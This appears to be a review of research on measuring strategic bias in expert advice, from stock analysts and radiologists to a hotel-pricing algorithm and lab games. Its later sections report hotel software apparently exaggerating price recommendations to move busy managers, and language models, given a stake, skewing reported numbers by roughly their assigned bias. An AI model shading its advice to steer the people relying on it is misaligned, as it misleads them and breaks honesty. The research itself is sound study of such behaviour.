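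The noise has dropped out of the equation. If experts are randomly assigned the incentive, and it changes nothing else, the two differences on the right are zero and only β is left. The researcher doesn't need to know the true numbers.

She needs the reports because receivers' actions may not show the same shift. Bayesian receivers who know about the incentive correct for it, so their average action stays the same however large β is.

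### When no coin is flipped

Experts usually have some say in their own incentives. Suppose a drug company starts paying doctors who are willing to take its money, and the doctors recommend its drug to the following shares of their patients:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who accept the money | 58% | 66% | 8 points |
| Doctors who refuse it | 50% | 52% | 2 points |

After the payments begin, the two groups differ by 14 points, but they already differed by 8 because doctors who liked the drug were more willing to work with its maker. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6 points as the effect of the payments, assuming that both groups would have changed equally without them.

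The subtraction doesn't work when incentives change what experts sincerely believe. A doctor paid by a drug company may read its trials more charitably and end up sincerely convinced. His systematic error s then rises with z, and the researcher can't separate that rise from β. Such a doctor would take the drug himself, while one who was only steering patients toward it might not.

Experts may also work harder when more is at stake. Suppose the honest adviser whose instrument sometimes gives random readings reports his best estimate, and higher stakes lead him to raise the probability of a correct reading from 0.5 to 0.8. When ω is 0.9, his average report rises from 0.60 to 0.76, and a researcher who studied only such cases would think the incentive had biased him upward. But when ω is 0.1, his average report falls from 0.40 to 0.24. Effort raises reports in strong cases and lowers them in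 weak ones, while a bias toward high numbers raises them all, so the researcher should look at both kinds of case.

### Stock analysts whose banks have shares to sell

Stock analysts at brokerage firms rate stocks on a five-step scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy". Their firms earn commissions when clients trade, and a "buy" can interest any investor, while a "sell" mostly interests those who already own the stock. Some analysts have a further incentive to recommend a stock because their firm belongs to an investment bank that underwrote it, meaning the bank helped the company sell its shares to the public. *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2004) uses this affiliation as the incentive that varies between analysts.

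Their main figures cover 121,130 recommendations on companies listed in New York between 1993 and 2002. About 9 percent came from affiliated analysts, and fewer than 5 percent of all recommendations were to sell. On a scale where 3 is "hold" and 4 is "buy", unaffiliated analysts averaged 3.76 and affiliated ones about a quarter of a point more, with a standard error of 0.01. Analysts at firms that never underwrote anything gave the lowest ratings.

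Affiliated analysts might instead be more positive because companies able to sell new shares really are better, which would be a difference in ω. But when Malmendier and Shanthikumar repeated the comparison using only companies that had recently issued stocks or bonds, the figures barely changed. The companies also fell short of their ratings. A portfolio built by literally following affiliated analysts' recommendations trailed the market by 17.8 percent over the next year, compared with 4.5 percent for one that followed unaffiliated analysts.

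Much of that gap may reflect the poor performance of newly issued shares in general. Among recent issuers alone, following affiliated analysts returned 11.5 percent over a year, following unaffiliated ones returned 13.8 percent, and buying every such stock returned 15.8 percent, all before adjusting for the market's return. Following affiliated analysts still did worst, but by a much smaller margin.

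Affiliated analysts also kept their positive recommendations about 70 days longer than other analysts did, but they replaced "hold" and "sell" ratings faster. Inattention would have slowed revisions to both kinds of rating.

But an analyst who sincerely thought too highly of the company would leave the same record, as Malmendier and Shanthikumar concede. Analysts choose many of the stocks they cover and are likely to choose ones they already like. A bank that agrees to underwrite a company presumably thinks well of it too. If several banks judge the same company with some error, the one most eager for the business is likely to be one that has overrated it, which economists call the *winner's curse*. Recommendations would then be too favorable, and affiliated ones more so, even if every analyst believed what he wrote.

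The timing of the rare negative recommendations is some evidence that the analysts' optimism was not sincere. Over the whole period, analysts issued 154 "sell" or "strong sell" recommendations on companies whose shares their banks had underwritten. They issued 69 of these in 2002, when their conflicts of interest were under official investigation. But share prices were also falling that year, which might have made sincere analysts less optimistic too.

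### Saying one thing in two ways

To separate strategic analysts from sincere optimists, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, compared analysts' stock recommendations with the same analysts' forecasts of company results. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too optimistic in both. One who wants small investors to buy, or wants to please the company's managers, has a reason to inflate the recommendation but little reason to inflate the forecast. Managers may even prefer a low forecast, since it is easier to beat.

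They found that many analysts did combine overly positive recommendations with less optimistic forecasts, and that this pattern was systematically related to measures of their incentives. General overoptimism can't explain the pattern. A more specific sincere belief might, because a recommendation depends on the share price and an earnings forecast doesn't, so an analyst could expect modest profits and still think the stock cheap. But analysts would have to think so more often when their employers had something to gain, which makes this explanation less convincing.

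Comparing what analysts tell different audiences may offer another check. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, start from a tension in earlier research, which found that analysts give overly optimistic recommendations to retail investors at large but useful information to a small circle of fund managers. If an analyst were less positive about a stock in private than in public at the same time, he could hardly have believed his public advice.

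### How investors traded on the advice

The 2004 study also followed the receivers. Malmendier and Shanthikumar treated trades below $20,000 as those of individuals and trades above $50,000 as those of institutions, and left out the trades in between. They then measured whether buyers or sellers were pressing to trade in the two days after each recommendation. For unaffiliated analysts the reactions were:

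| Recommendation | Large investors | Small investors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No significant reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No significant reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Sold | Sold |

Large investors read each recommendation as if it were one step lower, and they discounted positive recommendations further when the analyst was affiliated. Small investors took recommendations literally and did not significantly distinguish between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts, except after the very rare "strong sell".

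Small investors may not have known which analysts were affiliated, since finding out takes effort. But that can't explain why they took a "hold" at face value when fewer than one recommendation in twenty was to sell. They also didn't buy more than usual after recommendations from firms that never underwrite, even though such firms are easy to recognise as independent. The more small investors bought after a recommendation, the worse the stock did over the following year, while returns on large trades were 4 to 5 percentage points a year higher. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Analyze this* (2006) summarises a separate study of over 50,000 reports by 2,794 analysts, which also found that smaller investors seemed less aware of analysts' conflicts and made less money from their advice.

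The large investors' trades show that they thought the recommendations were too high. They would have made the same correction if the analysts had been sincerely optimistic, so their trades don't show what the analysts believed. The trades of small investors, who made no correction, show even less about what the analysts believed.

### Advisers who follow their own advice

An expert's own choices can show whether he believes the advice he gives others. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) compared the personal investments of Canadian financial advisers with those of their clients. The advisers mostly invested as their clients did. They traded often, chased past returns, diversified too little and preferred expensive, actively managed funds. Their net performance was about −3 percent a year, similar to that of their clients. Advisers who knowingly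 steered clients into expensive funds for the commission would presumably have bought cheaper ones for themselves.

An adviser might hold bad funds so that he can tell clients he owns them too. Linnainmaa and colleagues therefore looked at advisers who had left the industry and had no clients to impress. These former advisers kept investing in the same way.

That largely rules out the explanation that the typical adviser in this sample knew better and said otherwise. In the equation, much of the error was in s. Money may still have shaped s. Firms that depend on commissions may prefer to hire people who already believe in expensive funds, or may train employees to believe in them, and those beliefs could outlast the job. The finding still matters for policy, because an adviser who sincerely prefers expensive funds might keep recommending them after a ban on commissions.

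The method is hard to apply to experts who rarely or never handle their own cases, such as radiologists and judges.

### Radiologists who lean because they see less

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) studied radiologists in the US veterans' health system who checked chest X-rays for pneumonia. Some radiologists report pneumonia much more often than others. Researchers had usually attributed such differences to preferences, such as a greater willingness to risk a false alarm, but differences in skill could also cause them. Hospitals assign X-rays to radiologists more or less at random, so the radiologists compared see similar patients, and the differences can't be explained by some of them getting sicker ones.

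Missed cases help separate skill from preferences. Suppose two radiologists read X-rays from large, similar groups of patients, and the first reports pneumonia in 9 percent of his patients while the second reports it in 12 percent of hers. If they are equally skilled and the second just needs less evidence to report pneumonia, she flags the kinds of X-ray he would flag and some others, so she should miss no more cases than he does. If she misses more, she must be less skilled.

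Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. They estimate that skill accounts for 39 percent of the variation in diagnosis rates, so preferences alone can't explain the differences.

Lack of skill can by itself make an expert give one answer too often when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose 12 percent of patients have pneumonia and missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A radiologist who wants the best for her patients should then report pneumonia whenever its probability is above 10 percent. If she could diagnose perfectly, she would report it in 12 percent of patients. If she couldn't tell at all who had it, she would put every patient's chance at 12 percent and report it in all of them. Her goal is the same in both cases, so the difference in her reports comes entirely from noise. A researcher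 who assumed that noise never shifts reports in one direction would mistake the unskilled radiologist for a biased one.

The preferences that remain after accounting for skill may not be strategic. A radiologist may diagnose pneumonia on little evidence because she cares a great deal about missed cases, fears a lawsuit, or overestimates how common pneumonia is. Only fear of a lawsuit would make her distort a diagnosis to serve an aim that her patient doesn't share. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need something that changed one of them, such as a new liability law.

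### Film critics and a model of their motives

When no incentive varies enough to be useful, researchers have to rely on a model of what experts want. Fanny Camara and Nicolas Dupuis did this for American film reviews from 2004 to 2013, in *Structural Estimation of Expert Strategic Bias*. In their model, critics want a reputation for good judgment. A critic who dislikes a film that everyone expects to be good may fear that a negative review will make readers doubt his judgment, so he has a reason to go along with the expectation.

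A *structural estimate* of this kind begins with equations for how each critic would behave, given his ability, his concern for reputation and the film's prospects. The researcher then finds the values that best fit the reviews. Camara and Dupuis estimated how far critics favored expectations about a film over their own impression of it. This conservative bias averaged 8 to 11 percent for films with poor prospects and 13 to 15 percent for films with good ones, depending on the version of the model. A critic's existing reputation had a small effect on how he reported.

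Because the model gives critics different abilities, poor judgment alone doesn't account for the conformity. But an honest critic also has a reason to conform, if he takes his task to be giving his best estimate of the film. Suppose a film is good with probability 0.8 and his impression is right 70 percent of the time. If his impression is bad, the probability that the film is good is still

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

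He could recommend it in good conscience. Calling this a strategic distortion assumes that readers want his raw impression and will combine it with what they already know. The accuracy of the estimate depends on that assumption and the others in the model.

### Experiments in which the motive is known

In the laboratory, an experimenter can assign incentives at random and tell the expert the truth, so false advice can't come from ignorance. Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, had 80 business students at Indiana University play "consultants" and "clients". A consultant knew which of two projects, A or B, was good and recommended one of them. The client could take either project or an alternative whose value only he knew. The good project was usually worth $10 to the client and the bad one nothing. The consultant earned nothing if the client took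 the alternative.

In one condition the consultant earned $8 for either project, and in another she earned $10 for A and $5 for B. In both, the client knew her pay. In a further condition he knew only that she was equally likely to have either pay scheme. Finally, Chung and Harbaugh restored equal pay but made B worth only $5 when it was the good project. In the last five rounds of each condition, consultants and clients behaved as follows:

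| Consultant's pay | False claims for A | False claims for B | A accepted | B accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, and client knows it | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| Higher for A, and client knows it | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| Higher for A, client unsure | 56% | 19% | 52% | 72% |
| Equal, client unsure | 13% | 51% | 52% | 72% |
| Equal, but A worth more to client | 62% | 3% | 58% | 45% |

A false claim for A means recommending A when B was the good project, as a share of the cases in which B was good. (The acceptance rates in the two "unsure" rows are the same because clients couldn't tell these consultants apart.)

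The first two rows show the comparison that field studies try to make. Higher pay for A raised the rate of false claims for it by 30 percentage points, but consultants differed widely. Over the whole experiment, when lying paid, 7 of the 40 lied at least 80% of the time and 8 lied less than 20% of the time. An average β may therefore describe few of the individual experts.

When clients couldn't identify the consultants with equal pay, those consultants were untruthful in the opposite direction. They recommended B in half the cases where A was good, because clients were suspicious of A. Morris's model predicts this behaviour from good advisers who don't want to look biased, although here the penalty was an immediate lost sale rather than a damaged reputation.

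Field studies that use unconflicted experts as the standard of honesty have a problem, because these experts can skew their own advice to look unbiased. In the experiment, assuming each project is good half the time, consultants paid more for recommending A recommended it about 14 percentage points more often than consultants with equal pay when clients knew how each consultant was paid. When clients didn't know, the gap was about 38 points, because the equally paid consultants had shifted away from A. Independent stock analysts who want to look independent could widen the gap between affiliated and unaffiliated recommendations in the same way. Part of the increase in the experiment may come from practice, though, since every session ran the conditions in the same order.

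The last row shows that consultants can favor A even when they earn the same from either project. These consultants knew that clients would find A more attractive, so they recommended it in 62 percent of the cases in which B was good. A researcher who suspected a hidden commission on A would have been wrong, although the consultants did want to make a sale.

Clients' reactions were only a rough guide to the consultants' honesty. When clients knew that A paid the consultant more, they accepted 45 percent of recommendations for A. Given how often consultants lied, a client who cared only about average earnings should have accepted 68 percent. When clients didn't know the consultant's pay, they accepted 72 percent of recommendations for B, when they should have accepted 66 percent. Clients were too suspicious of the lie they expected and may have missed the lie in favor of B, though the second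 finding is tentative because there were only four sessions.

### Aligned advisers who give bad advice

An expert may also know the facts, want the best for the receiver and still advise badly. *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests* (Ballyk, 2025) describes a game in which the state is 1, 2 or 3 and the receiver wants an action as close to it as possible. Her usual action is 1. Her adviser is either a person who knows the state and earns more when she does well, or a computer that always recommends 3. She can't tell which, so she does best to accept a recommendation of 2 but stay at 1 when the recommendation is 3.

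When the state is 3, a well-meaning adviser should recommend 2. If he truthfully says 3, the receiver stays at 1, two steps from the best action, whereas 2 would leave her one step away. In the first of twenty rounds, only 21 percent of advisers used this strategy, and 63 percent always told the truth. After each round, the advisers saw how the receiver would have responded to either recommendation, yet by the final round only 45 percent had adopted the strategy.

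Ballyk then let advisers make a separate recommendation for each way the receiver might respond. Seventy-eight percent recommended 2 to a receiver who would reject 3, so most of them could work out the best advice and were willing to depart from the truth to give it. Asking advisers beforehand what they expected receivers to do raised the share of good recommendations by 36 to 84 percent in each round. Most advisers predicted the receivers' behaviour correctly, so false beliefs about receivers were not the main cause of poor recommendations. Ballyk concludes that without a prompt, advisers failed to think about the response that mattered.

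A researcher who scored these recommendations against the true state would rank the advisers in the wrong order. The more helpful advisers understate the state whenever it is 3, which looks like a bias toward the receiver's usual action, while the less helpful advisers' recommendations always match the state. Varying the advisers' pay might not correct the ranking, because an adviser who earned more from the receiver's success would have a stronger reason to understate.

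### Why the persuasion rate doesn't measure bias

Studies of advertising, news and political campaigns often summarise their results as a *persuasion rate*. Jun and Lee (2019), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define it as the share of people who take an action if they receive a message, among those who would not take it otherwise. Leaving out people who would act anyway avoids giving the message credit for preaching to the converted. If the message never puts anyone off the action, the rate is

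θ = (share who act with the message − share who act without it) / (1 − share who act without it)

In practice, researchers can often randomise only the offer of a message. Jun and Lee reanalysed an experiment that gave some households a free subscription to *The Washington Post* before an election for governor. In their sample of 701 people, 34.6 percent of those with the offer reported voting for the Democrat, compared with 29.6 percent of the others. The formula gives

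(0.346 − 0.296) / (1 − 0.296) ≈ 0.07

This is a lower bound on the persuasion rate of reading a newspaper, because many people ignored the offer and many who did not receive it read a newspaper anyway. The upper bound is 63 percent.

A commonly used estimate is meant to correct for this by also dividing by the offer's effect on readership. The offer raised the share of regular newspaper readers by only about 6 points, from 50 to 56 percent, so the estimate comes to 110 percent, which is impossible for a share. The correction fails because people who read only because of the offer may differ from everyone else. Jun and Lee estimate a persuasion rate of 81 percent for that group, with an 80 percent confidence interval of 12 to 100 percent.

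Even a precise persuasion rate would measure only influence. Neither the true state nor the adviser's aim appears in its definition. The judge who would acquit everyone without advice shows how little the rate depends on bias:

| Source of advice | Wants convictions? | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor who can't commit | Yes | 0% |
| Honest laboratory, perfect test | No | 30% |
| Honest laboratory, 80 percent accurate | No | 38% |
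| Prosecutor who commits to his best investigation | Yes | 60% |
| Honest laboratory with the same error rates | No | 60% |

The formula can also miss honest influence. Suppose half of a doctor's patients would take a drug without her advice. She persuades 20 percent of all her patients to start taking it because they need it, and another 20 percent to give it up because they don't. The share taking the drug stays at half, so the formula gives zero, even though she persuaded two-fifths of those who would not have taken it. The formula assumes that a message never dissuades anyone, which fits an advertisement better than an adviser who sometimes recommends against a drug.

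## How was strategic bias measured in a hotel-pricing algorithm?

Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) measured bias in software that recommends room prices to hotel managers. Like the study of film critics, their paper, *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses a model of motives. They estimate that when the software's information justifies a 10 percent price change, it recommends a change of about 12 percent. The study began as a CESifo working paper, and the final version appeared in *Management Science* in January 2026.

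### What the researchers could see

A European company provides the software to hundreds of independent hotels for a fixed fee. It gave the researchers data on nine of them, eight in resorts and one in a city. The hotels are family-run, with about 50 rooms each, and their managers spend only a small part of the week on prices. The data cover about 14 months and include nearly 6 million daily records of prices and recommendations, as well as about 60,000 bookings.

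When a manager logs in, she sees the current and recommended prices for each room. She can accept a set of recommendations with one click, but to set a different price she has to open another screen and type it in.

Garcia and colleagues could see the software's daily recommendations, the hotel's prices and when the manager changed them, but not the best price, what the manager knew or how the software worked. For their main analysis, they kept only cases where the price initially equaled the recommendation, so that any later gap reflected new information. That left about 2 million daily records and 76,090 price changes.

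The recommendation for a given room and arrival date changed about once a week, while managers changed the price about once every 35 days. The chance that they changed the price on a given day was below 1 percent if the recommendation hadn't moved since the last price change, and above 11 percent if it had moved by more than 10 percent. When managers did change a price, they matched the recommendation exactly in 84 percent of cases, and in 95 percent after a large move in the recommendation. When they set their own price instead, it moved on average by only 0.72 percent for each 1 percent move in the recommendation.

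Managers seem to find changing prices a chore. They rarely made small changes, and they changed prices mainly on certain days of the week, a pattern that didn't appear in the recommendations. One manager made 47 percent of her changes on Tuesdays and almost none on Sundays.

### A conflict over effort

The company and the manager both want profitable prices. The company advertises how much its clients' revenue has risen, so it gains when they do well. But changing a price takes effort from the manager and nothing from the company.

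Suppose the manager's loss is the square of the distance, in euros, between her price and the best price, and that changing the price adds 25 to her loss. If she charges 100 euros and the best price is 104, she leaves the price alone because her loss is only 16. She changes it only when the gap is more than 5 euros, while the company would like her to close every gap.

Suppose also that she can only keep her price or copy the recommendation, and that she believes the recommendation. If the software recommends 104, she does nothing and the company loses 16. If it recommends 106, she copies it and the company loses only 4. She then loses 29 (4 for the wrong price and 25 for the effort), so she would have been better off doing nothing.

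A manager who knows that the software exaggerates will allow for it. Suppose the best price is equally likely to be anywhere within 10 euros of the current one, and the company chooses a number k by which the software multiplies every change it recommends. If the manager expected no exaggeration, the company would gain by setting k at 1.1. She would then also act when the gap between the current and best price was between 4.55 and 5 euros, and each such gap costs the company more than 20 if she leaves the price alone. The prices she copied would be slightly wrong, but even for a gap of 10 euros the error would cost only 1.

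As k rises, these errors do more harm. In this example k settles at about 1.19, where a little more exaggeration would harm the company as much as it helped. The manager expects this exaggeration, so she acts only when the recommended change is above 6.03 euros, from which she infers a true gap above 5.09. The exaggeration therefore no longer makes her act more often. The company's average loss is 5.4, compared with 4.2 if its recommendations were honest and she believed them, and hers is 17.7 instead of 16.7. Like the adviser who reports a number, the company would do better if it could commit to honesty.

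### The model behind the estimate

The model of Garcia and colleagues gives the manager information of her own. The best percentage change in the price is the sum of three independent parts, x + y + z, each of which averages zero. The software knows x and recommends kx. The manager then proceeds as follows:

1. She sees the recommendation and how costly her time is that day. She can leave the price alone at no cost.
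2. If she pays a cost for her attention, she learns y, the news that comes to mind at once, such as the chef being on leave. She can then copy the recommendation.
3. If she pays a further cost to think, she also learns z and can set any price she likes. She chooses her estimate of x plus y and z.

In equilibrium, her belief about k is correct, and the company can't gain by secretly changing k. As in the example, the damage done by copied recommendations limits the exaggeration. In the same way, credulous receivers limited how much the adviser exaggerated to a mixed audience. These managers aren't credulous, but they often act as if they were, because copying is less work.

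Managers were more likely to copy recommendations for large price changes, although extreme advice usually has less influence in models of strategic advice. The model explains this by assuming that a large recommended change makes even a busy manager look at the price, and that a busy manager would rather copy the recommendation than type in a different price. Basic cheap talk also fits the data poorly, because it predicts clumps of prices, whereas the prices that managers typed in rose smoothly with the recommendations.

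Requiring the software to multiply every change by the same number keeps the model manageable. Garcia and colleagues checked this restriction by simulating the best recommendation for signals of different sizes. Even for very large signals, that recommendation would have reduced the company's losses by only about half a percent.

### Reading the bias from managers' responses

The researchers chose values for the unknown quantities that made the model reproduce seven features of the record. Each feature helps mainly with one of the unknowns, although the computer fits them all together:

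| Feature of the record | Value in the pooled data | What it mainly helps to determine |
|---|---|---|
| Prices changed per day | 3.8% | Cost of attention |
| Changes that copy the recommendation | 84% | Cost of thinking |
| The same share after a large recommended change | 95% | How much the costs vary |
| How closely price changes follow recommended ones | – | Exaggeration, k |
| Typical size of recommended changes | 6.8% | The software's information, x |
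| Typical gap between price and recommendation | 3.5% | What the manager learns by thinking, z |
| Typical size of price changes | 7.4% | What comes to her mind at once, y |

Managers' inaction and copying therefore reveal the costs, while the prices they type in reveal how much they discount the recommendations. If a manager moved her price by 0.72 percent for every 1 percent recommended, and did so only to correct for exaggeration, k would be 1/0.72, or about 1.39. But managers choose when to type in a price, and this makes the exaggeration look larger than it is.

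Suppose the software recommends a rise of 12 percent and the manager infers that x is 10. If y adds 2, the recommendation is right and she copies it. If y subtracts 2, copying would overshoot by 4, so she is more likely to think further and type in her own price. Typed prices therefore come disproportionately from cases where her own news contradicts the recommendation, and on average they rise by less than 10 percent. After allowing for this, Garcia and colleagues estimate k at 1.2 for the pooled data. Their estimates for each of the nine hotels imply values from about 1.08 to 1.67, although the paper's introduction gives a range of 1.05 to 1.5.

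### Could an honest forecasting error look the same?

The study can rule out some kinds of honest error. If the software only lacked information about y and z, typed prices would scatter around the recommendation but still move one for one with it on average. Exaggeration, unlike this kind of noise, affects the slope of typed prices against recommendations.

Garcia and colleagues also considered the case where the software is sometimes wrong and the manager always knows better. The software should then adopt her price whenever she rejects a recommendation. The recommendation did change immediately after 83 percent of rejections, but it matched the manager's price in only 13 percent of those cases.

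The researchers also found no sign of a bias in one direction. Software that helped hotels collude would push prices up, and software that maximised revenue instead of profit would push them down, but managers responded almost identically to recommended rises and cuts.

One honest error, passing on a noisy signal without correcting for the noise, is much harder to exclude. A good forecaster shrinks a noisy signal towards what she expected beforehand. Suppose the best price change has a variance of 1 and the software's signal adds noise with a variance of 0.2. The best estimate is then the signal divided by 1.2. Software that passed on the raw signal would exaggerate by a factor of 1.2 without serving any aim of the company. A manager who understood this would discount the advice just as she would discount a strategic exaggeration.

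The paper excludes this explanation by assuming that the company chooses k to suit itself. Garcia and colleagues argue that passing on raw signals would be very costly, because managers so often copy the recommendation. They also estimated k without that assumption, from the managers' behaviour alone. These estimates showed somewhat less exaggeration but were highly correlated with the first ones across hotels. This is some evidence for strategy, since a careless forecaster would have no reason to exaggerate by the amount that suits the company. But both sets of estimates were based on the same records, so they would probably have agreed to some extent anyway.

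A second assumption is that managers have the right beliefs about the software. The 0.72 shows how far managers discount its recommendations. If they wrongly distrusted accurate software, they might discount them just as much, and the researchers would mistake that distrust for a response to exaggeration. To check this, the researchers would need to know the best price in each case. Garcia and colleagues suggest measuring the bias directly in settings where researchers can learn the best choice afterwards.

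### What the bias costs, and what automation would save

To estimate the cost of the conflict, Garcia and colleagues simulated several ways of setting prices. They compared the losses from wrong prices with those of a hotel that never changed its prices:

| Who sets the price | Share of the loss that remains, across nine hotels |
|---|---|
| Manager without recommendations | 99.6–100% |
| Manager with recommendations | 98.4–99.8% |
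| The same, ignoring the cost of her effort | 96.7–99.1% |
| Software that still exaggerates | 67.3–96.1% |
| Software that doesn't exaggerate | 64.3–96.1% |

Managers with recommendations do little better than managers who never act. Full automation would remove between 4 and 36 percent of the loss. Most of that gain, about 80 percent, would come from changing prices more often. Only about 10 percent would come from ending the exaggeration, and the remaining 10 percent from processing information without effort.

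Automation does better in the simulations than leaving managers in charge, even though managers have access to more information than the software. The pooled estimates imply that the software has about 31 percent of the relevant information, while the paper's text gives a figure below 20 percent. Managers' information is worth little in practice because thinking takes them about ten times as much effort as paying attention, so they seldom do it. If both took little effort often enough, a hotel with a well-informed manager would do better to leave her in charge.

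The savings are less certain than they appear in the table. The company and the managers regularly exchange information about local demand, and a manager who no longer set prices might share less of it. The model also treats each decision separately, whereas a real manager may wait for more news before acting. Garcia and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Did anyone design the software to exaggerate?

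The University of Salzburg's summary of the study, *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, states that the AI adviser "has an incentive to exaggerate its price recommendations". The company has this incentive, but the study doesn't show that anyone there acted on it. Garcia and colleagues had no access to the algorithm, so they assume its designer wants the most profitable prices and correctly predicts how managers will respond. They then ask how much exaggeration would follow.

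Even if the model is right about k, the exaggeration could have arisen in several ways. Engineers could have added it deliberately, or the company could have tried several versions of its software and kept the one that raised clients' revenue most. If bolder recommendations got managers to act, that process would produce strategic bias without anyone intending it. If the software simply passed on raw signals, the exaggeration would be a systematic error rather than strategic bias.

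The company could separate these cases with an experiment that lets the software set prices automatically for some randomly chosen rooms and requires a manager's approval for the rest. If the company exaggerates strategically, it would stop doing so for the automatic rooms, where nobody needs persuading. If the software passes on raw signals, it would overreact in both groups. The results would be less clear if the company had built the exaggeration into its forecasts and didn't adjust them for automatic pricing, a possibility that Garcia and colleagues include in their simulations. In that case, it would help to inspect the code and the records of how the company tuned it.

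### Pricing games in which the experimenters set the bias

In the laboratory, researchers can choose the bias and see whether receivers' actions reveal it. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments of this kind.

In the first, 107 participants set prices between 10 and 100 in markets of three, with new competitors in each of ten rounds. Whoever set the lowest price earned that amount and the others earned nothing, so everyone had a reason to undercut and the equilibrium price was 10. Some participants got price recommendations that averaged 55. They knew the recommendations came from an algorithm, but not that the experimenters had set them far above the equilibrium.

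Participants who each received their own recommendation started with prices about 7 points higher than those without advice, a difference that was significant only in a one-sided test. Participants who shared a recommendation with their competitors did not start higher. Prices then fell towards about 20 in the first group and 17 in the second, while the average without advice stayed at around 33. A few participants kept that average up by setting very high prices, apparently to invite cooperation. An analyst who compared only the later prices would have concluded that the advice was biased downwards.

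The advice still had some influence. Participants set a price above the one recommended to them less than 4 percent of the time, significantly less often than would be expected if they had ignored the advice. They may have treated the recommended price as a ceiling because they expected competitors to undercut it.

The second experiment reversed the direction of the bias. In each of 25 rounds, 129 participants in fixed groups of three chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. The equilibrium was 24.75 units each, but all three would earn most by producing 16.5. From the second round on, the algorithm recommended the most profitable response to the competitors' previous output, plus a little noise. In one condition, it also subtracted 8.25 units. The estimates for the final round were:

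| Advice | Output per participant | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 435 |
| Individual, unbiased | 24.9 | 591 |
| Shared, unbiased | 27.4 | 448 |
| Individual, biased towards low output | 21.5 | 701 |

The bias was 8.25 units, but the biased advice lowered output to only 3.3 units below the equilibrium. When competitors produce less, the most profitable response is to produce more, so the recommendations rose as output fell. If each competitor produces q, the algorithm recommends 49.5 − q − 8.25 on average. Setting this equal to q gives 20.6, so even participants who always obeyed would have ended up only about 4.1 units below the equilibrium. The small drop therefore doesn't mean that participants ignored more than half of the bias. An analyst who didn't know how the recommendations responded to the market would have underestimated the bias.

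This advice also differs from the hotel software's because its bias favours the people who receive it, at consumers' expense. But each participant could earn more by producing more while the others held back. Participants may therefore depart from the advice because they are competing with each other, even if they fully trust it.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 300 participants, who played in pairs as competing firms in five long games. At the start of each game, one group could hand their pricing over to an algorithm, a second could get recommendations that they were free to override, and a third had no algorithm. The algorithm's bias was learned from simulated markets rather than set by hand. It charged the monopoly price of 4 when both firms had done so in the previous round, and dropped to 1 to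 punish a firm that undercut.

Participants knew that the algorithm could raise their profits. Between 45 and 86 percent adopted it, depending on the group and the game, and more did so when they could override it. But a firm that charged 3 while its competitor charged 4 earned 180 in that round instead of 120, and participants repeatedly overrode the recommendations or undercut the algorithm's prices. By the last game, prices in both groups with access to the algorithm were significantly lower than in the group without it.

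## Do language models and learning algorithms advise like strategic senders?

When researchers give a language model a stake in the receiver's action, it tends to exaggerate, whereas cheap-talk theory predicts that it will become vague. A simpler algorithm that learns from its own rewards doesn't settle on the predicted advice either, and both reveal more information than any equilibrium allows.

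An AI system's advice can lean one way because of its prompt, its training or a systematic mistake. Bias from a prompt goes away when the operator deletes the instruction that caused it. Bias from training remains when the prompt changes, because the reward that produced it also shaped how the system answers other prompts. A systematic mistake also remains when the prompt changes, but correcting the facts the system relies on would remove it.

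### Exaggeration instead of vagueness

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had four language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B) play the adviser, who reports a number between 0 and 1. Each prompt stated the true number ω and the model's bias b, explained what each side wanted, and asked for one short message. Each model sent 3,000 messages, one for each combination of 200 numbers, five levels of bias and three prompt wordings, for a total of 12,000.

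A program took the place of the receivers. It learned from the messages and the true numbers how to estimate ω from a message, and the researchers treated its estimate as the receiver's action. They then divided the range into 20 equal parts and scored how much the action revealed about which part ω was in. A score of 1 means that the action identified the part exactly, and 0 means that it revealed nothing.

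| Bias b | Models' score | Score in the most informative equilibrium | Typical report | Average action if receivers believe the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1 | ω | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.007 + 0.999ω | 0.51 |
| 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.035 + 0.994ω | 0.53 |
| 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.077 + 0.968ω | 0.56 |
| 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.130 + 0.904ω | 0.58 |

The models revealed 1.8 to 4.2 times as much as senders do in the most informative equilibrium. They revealed less as their bias grew, but never came close to reporting only an interval. Their typical report was roughly the truth plus the bias. At the highest bias they added about 0.13 to low numbers and only about 0.03 to high ones, perhaps because the receiver couldn't choose an action above 1.

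With no bias, the reports matched the truth almost perfectly. The prompts used the same 200 numbers at every level of bias, so the assigned payoff caused the offset, not a failure to read the number. Field researchers who study human experts can rarely make such a well-controlled comparison.

The wording of the prompt made little difference. One version told the model to maximise its own payoff and another stressed accurate and honest communication, but their scores differed by less than 0.04, and the direction of the difference depended on how the researchers interpreted the messages. Both versions stated the model's payoff, so neither removed the incentive.

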